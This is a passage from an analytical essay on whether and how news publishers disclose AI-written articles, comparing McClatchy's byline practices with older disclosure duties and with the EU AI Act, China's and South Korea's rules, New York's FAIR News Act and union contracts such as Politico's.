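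Estimates of how much AI text McClatchy now publishes are rough. *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites a figure of up to 20 percent of articles for McClatchy's newspapers in general, from the detection company Originality.ai. Mills Rodrigo attributes a 20 percent figure to an analysis of only two papers, the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star. If both cite the same analysis, the figure doesn't cover the whole chain.

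McClatchy also shows how using a real reporter's name can lead to exposure, because an employee, unlike an invented author, can complain about being credited with a machine's story. These employees also had a union to back them. That protection depends on having colleagues, a contract and some confidence about keeping one's job, all of which have been scarcer at McClatchy since September.

### Fewer machine bylines

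McClatchy could have credited the software instead of a reporter or an editor, as it did with the Miami Herald Bot. Fortune and Business Insider both tried AI bylines and dropped them, according to Fast Company Middle East. Its columnist sees fewer such bylines than before, though this is one observer's impression. ESPN still credits its writing bots at the top of their stories, and The Media Copilot credits "The Copilot", which wrote the article about Project Catalyst with Abu-Fadel as its editor.

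Fortune kept using AI after dropping the machine byline. Nick Lichtenberg, its business editor, used AI to produce more than 600 stories in about six months, though TheWrap reported eight months. Business Insider has published AI-generated stories handled by a human editor.

At the Cleveland Plain Dealer, reporters gather the facts, AI tools turn their material into a story, and the reporter gives final approval. The paper's top editor has argued for this arrangement, which leaves reporters more time for reporting. The paper generally uses an AI byline only when people contributed very little. Reporters have more control than under McClatchy's original plan, because the software works from their unpublished material and they decide whether the story is ready.

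The French magazine L'Express, by contrast, banned AI-generated articles in October 2026 (White, 2026, *L'Express Bans AI-Generated Articles*). A publisher with a ban doesn't have to decide whose name to put on AI-written articles, and the ban may attract people who want news written by humans, if they believe it. But keeping to a ban is harder, and Pangram flagged an article in both the New York Post and The Michigan Daily, a student paper, although both prohibited AI writing.

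The columnist suggests three causes for the retreat from AI bylines: Google's preference for human authors, readers' lower trust in labeled articles, and memories of early failures such as CNET's. All three give publishers a reason to avoid conspicuous labels, whatever they think readers deserve to know. An AI byline also makes each mistake easy to mock, as Gannett learned with "LedeAI".

### A byline as a promise to answer for the story

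There is also a principled case for keeping human names on AI-assisted stories. Bylined articles have always contained words the named reporter didn't write, because editors rewrite paragraphs, news agencies supply passages, and spelling and grammar programs change phrases. On this view, a byline means "I stand by all these words," as the Fast Company Middle East columnist puts it. Software can't apologise, lose its job or answer a reader's letter, so crediting it may leave nobody clearly responsible. In 2016, Kelly McBride made a similar argument about template stories.

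This argument is persuasive about who should answer for a story, and it fits the Plain Dealer's method well, but it doesn't justify McClatchy's original policy. People can't take responsibility for a text they didn't agree to and couldn't stop, and Vetter's rule based bylines on what a contract allowed. An editor's name makes more sense, since the editor chose to run the story.

But most readers probably assume that the person named in a byline wrote the article, so a human byline can mislead them even when that person has checked every sentence. The columnist accepts this and wants a specific note wherever AI did substantial drafting. With such a note, readers arguably learn more from a human byline than from "AI News Desk", because they know both who is responsible and what the software did. Without one, a human byline leaves the AI's role undisclosed, and the audit found a note on only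 five in 100 AI-generated articles.

Standing by a story also takes time. Lichtenberg's output comes to between three and five stories per working day, which one person could check. Lange said that staff at the Bee worried about editors having to manage the tool on top of their usual editing. After somebody noticed an error in one of the tool's articles, the paper removed the line without publishing a correction, which Columbia Journalism Review called an apparent violation of McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, replied that journalists had reviewed the article before publication and confirmed that it was factual. He said an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

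## What firms did under earlier duties to label, 2005 to 2025

McClatchy wrote its own policy on labelling AI text, so it could relax that policy whenever it liked. A legal duty takes that freedom away, at least on paper. Laws on AI-written news are too recent to show how publishers behave under one, but governments have long required firms to disclose other things that might put people off. Some of these older duties have run long enough for researchers to count who obeyed them. Four come fairly close to a label on automated news:

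| What the rule makes firms or people disclose | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind a ready-made television report | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Fines, $4,000 in one proposed case |
| That an article is an advertisement | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order to stop, then fines for breaking it |
| That a social media post is an advertisement | National consumer authorities in Europe | Varies by country |
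| That software helps to choose whom to hire, and how it treats different groups | New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |

### Video news releases

A video news release is a finished television report that a public relations firm makes for a client, usually a company. Stations get it free and can put it straight into a newscast. The Communications Act of 1934 requires American broadcasters to identify sponsors, and in April 2005 the FCC told stations that they generally had to disclose the source of these videos too. A month earlier, The New York Times had reported that at least 20 federal agencies had distributed hundreds of the videos, according to Pew Research Center's *Do You Know What's on Your TV News?* (2006).

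Farsetta and Price (2006) tracked 36 video news releases over ten months for the Center for Media and Democracy, a group that investigates public relations. In their report, *Fake TV News*, they found that stations had broadcast the releases 87 times. No station named the client, though one named the public relations firm working for DaimlerChrysler. The report's larger totals, 77 stations and 98 broadcasts, include satellite interviews that clients had arranged.

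That August the FCC wrote to the owners of all 77 stations, asking for footage and for any contracts with the suppliers. For a follow-up, *Still Not the News* (2006), Farsetta and Price picked 109 releases and had monitoring services search American television for phrases that only those releases were likely to contain. They then compared each match with the original video. Of 54 broadcasts between April and October, 48 disclosed nothing, and only two identified the client clearly.

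The share of broadcasts with any disclosure rose from about 1 percent in the first study to 11 percent in the second. Bad publicity may have helped. The FCC's letters are a less likely cause, because the second study began four months before the FCC sent them. Ten stations appeared in both reports, and only two of them disclosed their later broadcasts.

After the first report, the supplier D S Simon Productions tried to ensure disclosure by naming the client in brief text at the end of its videos and in the narrator's sign-off. Farsetta and Price found 15 newscasts that used this footage, and 12 of them did not disclose the client. A station that used only a short clip could accidentally omit the closing label. But WMGM, a station they list under Philadelphia, broadcast one release at full length with a single edit, which removed the on-screen label. Its reporter also read the script almost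 word for word but left out the spoken disclosure. Customers could also remove the AP's footnote.

The Radio-Television News Directors Association's own code said that stations should disclose these videos. But the association argued that the law required disclosure only for political or controversial subjects, or where a station had received "consideration", which it took to mean money. Stations usually got the videos free, so this reading would have exempted most of them. Someone familiar with the FCC's inquiry told Pew Research Center that "consideration" might also cover anything that reduced the cost of producing news. Some stations may have believed the association's reading, and others told Farsetta and Price that they had made mistakes.

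The FCC proposed fining the cable company Comcast $4,000 over one video, Consumerist reported. In October 2007, more than a year after the inquiry began, Columbia Journalism Review's *VNR Redux* described three new undisclosed cases at one station.

These videos are easier to police than automated news. An investigator can compare the broadcast with the original video, but an AI-written article has no original, and AI detectors can be wrong. Broadcasters also need FCC licences, which newspapers and websites don't. But hiding a client who wants to sell hearing aids is arguably worse than hiding the use of software, because the client has a commercial interest in the story.

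### Sponsored articles and paid posts

A sponsored article is an advertisement that looks like one of the publisher's own stories. Under the FTC's 2015 policy statement, such an article is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable readers about whether it is advertising. A label can prevent that only if readers notice and understand it.

*Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* (Pachal, 2026) cites a study in which fewer than 10 percent of consumers could identify sponsored articles as advertising. The study measured recognition by readers, so it can't show how many publishers obey the FTC. It does suggest that a publisher can label an article and still leave most readers unaware that it is advertising. It is doubtful that such a label satisfies the FTC, whose policy depends on what readers understand.

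AI labels seem easier to notice than advertising labels. Most participants in the second Trusting News experiment saw the AI labels placed beside or below an article. But seeing a label is easier than recognizing that a whole article is an advertisement.

Pachal also cites a survey by Contently, a content-marketing company, in which two-thirds of readers said they had felt deceived on realising that an article or video was sponsored. This is some evidence that people get angry when they find out late, a reaction the experiments on AI labels didn't measure. But the survey may overstate how readers react to hidden automation, because a sponsored article conceals an attempt to sell them something. A publisher that uses software to write a football report usually has no such motive.

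European consumer law also requires social media influencers to say when a post is advertising. In 2024 the European Commission published a check of 576 influencers by consumer authorities in 22 member states, Norway and Iceland. According to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, 97 percent had posted commercial content, but only 20 percent systematically labelled it.

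Some of the other four in five influencers had posted no advertising, and others had labelled part of it, so De La Feld (2024) slightly overstated the finding by concluding that they had all broken the rules. The authorities planned to contact 358 influencers, or 62 percent, for further investigation.

Many influencers may not have thought of themselves as businesses. De La Feld reports that 78 percent were trading commercially but only 36 percent had registered as traders. Among the 40 percent who promoted their own products or brands, 60 percent failed to disclose this consistently or at all, according to Mondaq's *Huge numbers of influencers in Europe routinely flout disclosure rules, study finds*. Some probably assumed their followers already knew the brand was theirs.

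The influencers are a better guide to how one-person news sites would treat an AI labelling law than to how Gannett would, because newspaper companies have lawyers and editors and can't plead ignorance as easily. Officials can spot influencers' advertising much more easily than automated text, since they can usually see the product, yet only a fifth of the influencers labelled it systematically.

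### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to an AI label because it requires employers to disclose automation itself. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to assess applicants or candidates for promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit of it for racial and sex bias. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

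The audit compares how often the software favours each group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but an employer that publishes a low ratio gives anyone who might sue evidence to use.

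For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these disclosures in the autumn of 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The shares were little different among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, of which 14 had an audit and 12 a notice.

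The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have sent their notices only to people who applied, and some may have decided that the law didn't cover their software. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use identical software, and only the one that admits to giving it more weight has to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or exempt from it.

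They also contacted employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. One employer published the audit the law calls for, but with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Employers with bad results had a reason to hide them. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

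By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not meet the law's definition, though, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

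The city did little to find out. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the enforcing department said it had received few complaints, lacked expertise in AI and had been given no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach".

New York State's comptroller published a review of this enforcement in December 2025. The city had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls to file complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

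Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, add that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The city's check therefore couldn't catch an employer that hadn't published one. Montal and Reich's study of automated bylines had a similar limitation.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller's office concluded that the department could do so. The department's attitude may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more staff and money and an interest in decisions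 made by algorithms.

### Four responses to a mandate

Firms in these cases complied fully, used labels that people missed, relied on a definition to escape the rule, or ignored it. Publishers could respond to a duty to label automated news in the same ways:

| Response | Example from an older duty | Possible equivalent in news |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | A station clearly names the client behind a video | A plain note above the story says that software wrote it |
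| A label people miss | Readers overlook the label on a sponsored article | The explanation appears only after a click on the byline |
| Use of a definition | An employer says the software's score wasn't decisive | A publisher says an editor's changes made the story human work |
| Ignoring the rule | A station cuts the supplier's label | A reporter's name appears on a model's draft without a note |

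The best defense of a publisher that relies on a definition is that lawmakers limit labeling rules for a reason, such as to avoid requiring a warning on every story that went through a spelling checker. But only the publisher knows how much an editor changed, just as only the employer knows how much weight it gave a score. If a rule depends on that fact, an outsider can't easily tell an honestly exempt publisher from one that is ignoring the law.

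Publishers had tried two of these responses before any law required them to disclose AI use. CNET put its label behind the byline, and McClatchy held that substantial rewriting could remove the need for an AI note. Publishers are likely to respond to a mandate in the same ways, though they may take more care when a regulator can fine them.

### Detection and the size of the fine

A legal duty adds a fine, F, to the loss from exposure, L, in the earlier formula. If the regulator fines every firm that somebody exposes, silence still pays while the yearly cost of a label, c, is greater than the expected loss:

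c > p × (L + F)

A large fine therefore has little effect when the chance of exposure, p, is close to zero. Farsetta and Price estimated that stations were offered about 5,000 video news releases in the six months of their second study. They tracked 109, or about 2 percent. If nobody else was checking, an unlabelled release had roughly a 2 percent chance of being one they tracked. At $4,000 a case, the expected fine was at most 0.02 × $4,000, or $80, so public embarrassment was probably the bigger worry.

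New York's penalties look much more serious, but an employer that cares only about money could still reasonably risk them if fines are unlikely. At the top rate of $1,500 a day, one violation that lasts a year costs $547,500. If the chance of a fine is 1 percent, the expected cost is $5,475, and publishing a bad audit might lead to a discrimination suit that costs far more. The city seldom looked for violations, so it doesn't seem to have tested whether these fines would change behaviour.

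Complaints do little to raise p, since people rarely complain about something they can't see. Viewers couldn't tell that a company had paid for a news report, and job seekers usually don't know how an employer weighs a score. Readers of automated news are in much the same position as those job seekers. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers that a lack of complaints doesn't mean they are safe, because a systematic review can find violations that no individual would report.

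### Looking for a duty that firms obeyed

No available count shows compliance with these duties becoming high. The closest to a success is a related rule on affiliate links, which pay a website when a reader buys something through them. Pachal writes that legitimate sites disclose this income on any page with such links, as the FTC requires. But he gives no compliance rate, and he presumably wouldn't call a site legitimate if it hid this income. If disclosure is as common as he suggests, publishers can get used to a routine label. It may help that the label loses them little money, because a reader who wants an air fryer will probably buy it anyway.

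The four cases may also make firms look worse than they usually are. Campaigners and regulators tend to measure compliance where they suspect trouble, and a rule that everyone obeys attracts less research. These figures therefore don't justify predicting that only a fifth, or a twentieth, of publishers would obey a law on AI labels.

They are a better guide to how to write such a law. Farsetta and Price wanted the client's name on screen throughout a video, so that a station couldn't remove it by trimming the end. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register of audits, so that researchers wouldn't have to search for them and reports that employers now overwrite would be preserved. A newspaper could file its AI-written stories in a similar register. But to find the stories that a publisher left out, an enforcer would probably still need the publisher's internal records or an employee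 willing to talk.

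## 2023 to 2026: Laws and contracts that require labels on AI-written news

Since August 2, 2026, publishers in the European Union have had to label some AI-written news, whereas the disclosure rules for television stations, influencers and employers covered only practices that resemble it. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2026, and union contracts already restrict how some American newsrooms use AI.

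### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the 2024 AI Act, requires disclosure when AI has generated or altered text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule, Article 50(4), applies to "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system in their work, so a newspaper that writes a story with a language model is responsible for the label.

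The article's editorial exemption lifts the duty if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and the text has gone through human review or editorial control.

The European Commission's guidelines on the article (2026) count a text as published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. "Public interest" is also broad. *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026), a summary by the marketing trade site PPC Land, lists politics, justice, public health and consumer safety, along with economic, scientific or cultural developments that merit public debate. An AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision falls within the rule, but a school football result may not.

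Most template stories probably fall outside Article 50(4) as well, because the Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Under the article, the AP could have published its 2014 earnings stories without a label. The rule therefore leaves out much of the automated journalism that publishers did not disclose before 2020.

For human review to count, the Commission requires someone with relevant expertise to examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Running a spelling checker or glancing at the story before approving it isn't enough. If the publisher uses AI to change the text after an editor has signed off, the exemption lapses, although the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* limits this to material changes. Somebody would therefore have to check the text again after a tool like McClatchy's turned a finished article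 into a new version.

Regulators can fine a publisher up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A news group with a turnover of €200 million could in theory pay €15 million, since 3 percent would be €6 million. A local publisher with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Authorities can act on a complaint or on their own initiative. New York City's department was reluctant to act on its own initiative under the city's hiring law.

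The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. It didn't give publishers more time. Their duty to show readers a label still began on August 2, and it covers text that a model wrote before that date but the publisher released afterwards.

### Where the label goes

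A voluntary code of practice suggests how to comply. The European Commission published the final version on June 10, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission also offers free icons that read "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" or just "AI", and publishers can add their own wording to the last one. In user tests, people noticed and understood versions with a word such as "modified" more easily than the letters alone.

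PPC Land reports that the code lets publishers put the label above the text, near the headline, or in the colophon, the block of small print that names a publication's owner and staff. Few readers look at the colophon, so a publisher could follow that part of the code and still leave most of its audience uninformed. But the code also requires the label to be clearly visible when people first encounter the text, which should rule out the most obscure placements.

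The Commission's guidelines on deepfakes, which Article 50(4) also covers, are stricter. People must be able to perceive the label without special tools or "dedicated actions". If regulators read the rule on text the same way, an explanation that appears only after a click, like the one behind CNET's byline, wouldn't be enough.

Around 190 organisations had signed the code by July 31, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The total includes AI developers as well as organisations that publish AI content, so it is a poor measure of how many newspapers intend to label anything. Signing has a practical advantage, because regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other firms must show compliance another way and may get more requests for information.

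The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines on July 20 but said they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. Publishers had to obey the law from August 2, whether or not the guidelines had been adopted.

### What the editorial exemption leaves unlabelled

A good argument for the exemption is that an editor who has checked a story and takes responsibility for it gives readers much of what a byline is supposed to. Without the exemption, the law might also require the same label on a carefully edited article and on one nobody read before publication.

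Under Article 50(4), a publisher that properly checks an AI-written story doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote it. The exemption is based on the assumption that readers care mainly about accuracy, but some object to the software itself, however well an editor checks the story.

The exemption also depends on work that outsiders can't see. CNET said editors had worked on all of its AI drafts, yet basic errors got through. A European regulator reviewing a similar article would have to decide whether the editor had checked the facts badly or hadn't checked them at all. Fact-checking should have caught many of the invented claims that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers, so some of those newspapers would probably have struggled to show that they qualified for the exemption.

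The cost of review matters too. Take the hypothetical publisher that earns $5 from each automated story and loses 10 percent of that, or 50 cents, by labelling it. If an editor costs $30 an hour and needs ten minutes to check the facts, the review costs

$30 × 10/60 = $5

For cheap, routine articles, a label costs much less than a real review, so an honest publisher has good reason to use the label. But just clicking "approve" costs less than either, and readers can't tell it from a real review. Publishers will be most tempted to abuse the review exemption for the kinds of stories they produce in the largest numbers.

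### China and South Korea

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on September 1, 2025. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. They apply mainly to AI services and the platforms that distribute content, but anyone who posts AI-generated material on a platform must also declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated, even if nobody declared it. The rules have no equivalent of Europe's editorial exemption.

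An AI service may supply a text without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months. An official who suspects a publisher could compare its articles with the AI company's records, which could help with the problem that prevented officials from enforcing older duties.

Large Chinese platforms, including WeChat and Douyin, introduced labelling tools when the rules took effect, but there seems to be no count of how many AI-written news stories carry a label. China's government also controls the press far more tightly than European or American governments do, so high compliance there would be weak evidence of what publishers would do elsewhere.

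South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it and to label what it produces, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It also counts businesses as users if they only use someone else's AI tool, so a newspaper that drafts a story with a commercial chatbot generally has no duty to label it. The law may therefore make AI text easier to identify at its source without requiring publishers to disclose it to readers.

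### New York's FAIR News Act

In June 2026, the New York State Senate voted 53 to 7 for a bill aimed directly at news, the Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, and the Assembly passed it by 130 to 1 (Whittaker, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*). The bill covers news, weather, traffic, sport and entertainment that people can read, watch or hear in the state (New York State Senate, *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*, 2025). Any item that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" must carry a conspicuous notice of this at the top. Audio needs a spoken notice at the start.

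Unions had supported a much broader bill. The Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) describes provisions that would have required a human employee to review AI content before publication and stopped companies from replacing workers with AI. Publishers would also have had to tell staff how they used the technology. Legislators removed all these provisions and kept the labelling requirement. They later added a provision allowing the state's attorney general to ask a court to order a publisher to stop breaking the law and to impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

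These penalties could add up quickly. If a court treated 100 unlabelled articles as 100 offences, the total would be

$1,000 + 99 × $5,000 = $496,000

If a publisher loses 50 cents by labelling a story and faces a $5,000 penalty for not labelling it, labelling is cheaper on average when the chance of paying the penalty exceeds one in 10,000.

The penalties may rarely apply, however, because the bill exempts anything eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only human authorship, so an article written entirely by a model doesn't qualify. But the US Copyright Office holds that a larger work can still qualify if it includes AI-generated material. A reporter who rewrites and adds to a model's draft could therefore remove the need for a label.

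The European and New York exemptions can give opposite results, because the first depends on how carefully somebody checked the text and the second on how much of it a person wrote:

| How the story was made | EU rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes about a council vote and nobody checks it | Label | Label |
| An editor checks the facts of that story but changes nothing | No label | Probably a label |
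| A reporter substantially rewrites the draft, and an editor checks it | No label | Probably no label |
| A template turns company results into a story | Probably no label | No label |

The second row shows the main advantage of New York's approach for a reader who wants to know who wrote the story. The disadvantage of this approach is that a publisher has to apply copyright law to find out whether an article needs a notice, and the result can depend on the article's details.

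Even the New York State Broadcasters Association, which opposes the bill, concedes in its *NY Legislative Update* that the practical effect "may be minimal", because nearly everything stations broadcast is eligible for copyright. The bill would affect automated local news more than broadcasting, since some publishers run a model's text with very few changes.

### Waiting for the governor

Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to sign or veto the bill, and she doesn't seem to have announced a decision as of early December. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), a critical commentary from October 1, described the bill as still awaiting her action. If she signs it, the law would take effect 60 days later, which would be March 1, 2027 at the latest.

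Hochul did veto a different AI bill in November. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that it would have made companies that run generative AI systems warn users that the output might be inaccurate. The bill applied to chatbots and similar services and did not require labels on news articles.

Her reasons give some idea of how she might approach the FAIR News Act. She objected that the warning would have applied in every context, even to artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, and that this might conflict with free-speech protections. The news bill is narrower, which counts in its favour, but it regulates journalism, where those protections are especially strong. Whittaker had thought she would probably sign it, since she had recently promoted a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers.

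Hochul could also sign the bill in return for changes. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, notes that she negotiated amendments to at least five of the 61 bills she had just decided on, and lawmakers agreed to pass the changes the following year. An obvious change to request would be a clearer definition of "substantially".

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, expects a court to apply strict scrutiny to the bill. Few laws survive that test, which would require the state to show that the label requirement serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

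Calvert relies partly on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. The court held that the First Amendment protects a newspaper's editorial judgment about what to print.

Supporters can reply that a label takes up one line and states a fact, while Florida's law made newspapers give space to their opponents' opinions. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court has also applied a much more lenient test when states require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. But Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that advertising gets less protection than editorial work. In an interview for the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines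 for Journalists* (2026), he argued that singling out one technology for a label forces a newspaper "to take a position on this public controversy".

The legislature helped Rottman's argument by writing in the bill's opening findings that AI content contains falsehoods and plagiarism and that the government has "a strong interest in the preservation of human news work". Stating its opinion of the technology makes the label harder to defend as neutral information for readers.

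Rottman also fears that a court could stop a newspaper from publishing. The text allows a judge to forbid "the continuance of such violation", and a publisher could presumably end the violation by adding the notice. That is a smaller threat than a ban on the story, but an editor who thought a label unnecessary might still have to print one or withdraw the article.

The power to investigate seems a more serious problem. The attorney general could issue subpoenas to find out how a newsroom made a story. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, objects that this lets the state examine how journalists gather and report the news. A newsroom's drafts and messages can identify confidential sources. An attorney general might also be more inclined to investigate a newspaper that had criticised the state government.

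But the record of older disclosure duties suggests that a labelling law would catch very few publishers if investigators couldn't see internal records. That access makes the FAIR News Act enforceable, but it is also the strongest reason for journalists to oppose it. The bill has no provision to reduce this conflict, but a law could do so by requiring publishers to keep a simple log of which stories a model drafted, separate from reporters' notes, and limiting investigators to that log.

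Some opponents also raise practical objections. The broadcasters worry that a station could be liable for running an outside supplier's story without knowing that AI wrote it. This is a fair point, because the AP and others supply thousands of publishers, though a contract could require suppliers to say when they use AI. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute argues that small newsrooms will label everything or give up AI because they can't afford legal advice. That is hard to reconcile with the broadcasters' view that nearly all their content is exempt, but both could be partly right, because a small publisher may not trust an exemption it doesn't understand.

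Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, sympathises with people who want regulation but finds the word "substantial" too vague. She asks whether polishing grammar would be acceptable while using a model for research would not. The bill's sponsor, Patricia Fahy, partly answered this in the Senate debate when she confirmed that spell check doesn't count. Neither Fahy's answer nor the bill's text settles the harder case of a reporter who keeps half of a model's draft.

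Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, makes the best practical argument for a law. He told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that publishers "don't have to follow their own guidelines" and can change them at will. McClatchy changed its guidelines in April 2026.

### Contracts and the Politico ruling

A union contract can stop a publisher from changing its rules at will, and it avoids the constitutional problem because the government doesn't write it. Rottman, who opposes the New York bill, says contract negotiations have produced the strongest limits on AI in newsrooms. The NewsGuild of New York, which supports the bill and represents nearly 6,000 media workers, says its newsrooms have won safeguards in their most recent agreements.

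Politico, an American political news company, tested one of these agreements. Its contract with its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, required it to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect the journalists' work. If Politico used AI to gather news, it also had to follow the newsroom's ethical standards and have people oversee the results.

The dispute was partly over AI-written live summaries that Politico published during the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate. It also covered a tool, later offered to paying subscribers, that generated policy reports from Politico's journalism. The union complained that Politico had given no proper notice of either product and that people weren't checking the output, which contained mistakes. Politico argued, in part, that newsroom rules didn't apply because teams outside the newsroom had built the products.

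In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled for the union on both notice and human oversight. He found that capturing a live event to summarise and publish it was plainly newsgathering. If other arbitrators reason the same way, publishers can't easily avoid such a clause by moving AI writing to another department. But each decision interprets one contract, so other arbitrators don't have to follow this one.

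The Politico case shows that a contract can be easier to enforce than a general law. The journalists knew which products the company had launched, had a right to complain, and could get a ruling without a regulator or an AI detector. But the clauses protected the journalists' jobs and standards, and neither required Politico to tell readers anything, so a union could accept an unlabelled AI story if its members had received notice and an editor had checked it.

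Contracts also don't cover many people. The Freelancers Union says the vast majority of freelance workers have no such protection, and small publishers often have no union.

Press councils, which hear complaints about journalism, cover some of the publishers that unions don't. The council for Dutch-speaking Belgium added guidance in 2023 asking newsrooms to be open about automated content. Italy's professional code, in force since June 2025, requires journalists to disclose their use of AI, and the body that enforces it can discipline its members. Most press councils can do little more than publish a critical finding, which may embarrass an established newspaper but is less likely to trouble an anonymous website.

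### The first months under a legal duty

Europe's rule had been in force for only four months by early December 2026, and no regulator appears to have published a fine or a count of labelled news articles. The guidelines, the code and its signatories are evidence of preparation, but they don't show whether European readers now see more labels than they did in July. China has had compulsory labels for longer, but most of what is visible there is the work of platforms, and South Korea hasn't begun to impose fines.

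Researchers could repeat the American audit on European newspapers, comparing the share of AI-generated articles that carry a label before and after August 2. An increase would suggest that the law had some effect, particularly if labeling didn't also increase in countries without such a law. If the share stayed near 5 percent, the result would be much harder to interpret, because publishers might be ignoring the rule or might have checked the other 95 percent and used the exemption.

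New York City's hiring law produced the same ambiguity, but European regulators can do more about it. Without waiting for a complaint, they could ask a sample of publishers for records showing who reviewed particular articles and what the reviewers checked. A publisher that had reviewed its stories would have records to provide.

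## 2023 to 2026: Testing the publishers' record against AI developers' voluntary commitments

In the European Union, a publisher now needs a legal ground for leaving an AI-written story about public affairs unlabelled. The companies that build language models made many of their transparency promises, known as voluntary commitments, without any such law. The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now require developers to disclose certain things, but many of the promises came before those laws or go beyond them. They therefore show what developers do when disclosure is mostly their choice, as it was for publishers from 2010.

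### Four predictions

If AI developers behave like news publishers, four things should follow:

| Prediction | What publishers did |
|---|---|
| Firms disclose what costs them little | In the audit of American newspapers, the only AI-generated articles with a disclosure were environmental stories such as weather forecasts |
| They drop disclosures that lose customers | Fortune and Business Insider gave up AI bylines, and McClatchy stopped adding AI notes automatically to explainers designed for Google |
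| They read vague terms narrowly | Broadcasters took "consideration" to mean money, so that free videos needed no disclosure |
| Outside detection changes their behaviour more than promises do | CNET moved its explanation into view only after an outsider had pointed it out |

The prediction about lost customers has the weakest basis, because publishers acted on a fear of losing readers, and nobody has shown that Fortune or Business Insider lost any because of AI bylines. Most of the evidence about developers was also public before anyone could have drawn these predictions from the publishers' history, so a case that fits a prediction only loosely shouldn't count for much.

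### Promises in Washington and Seoul

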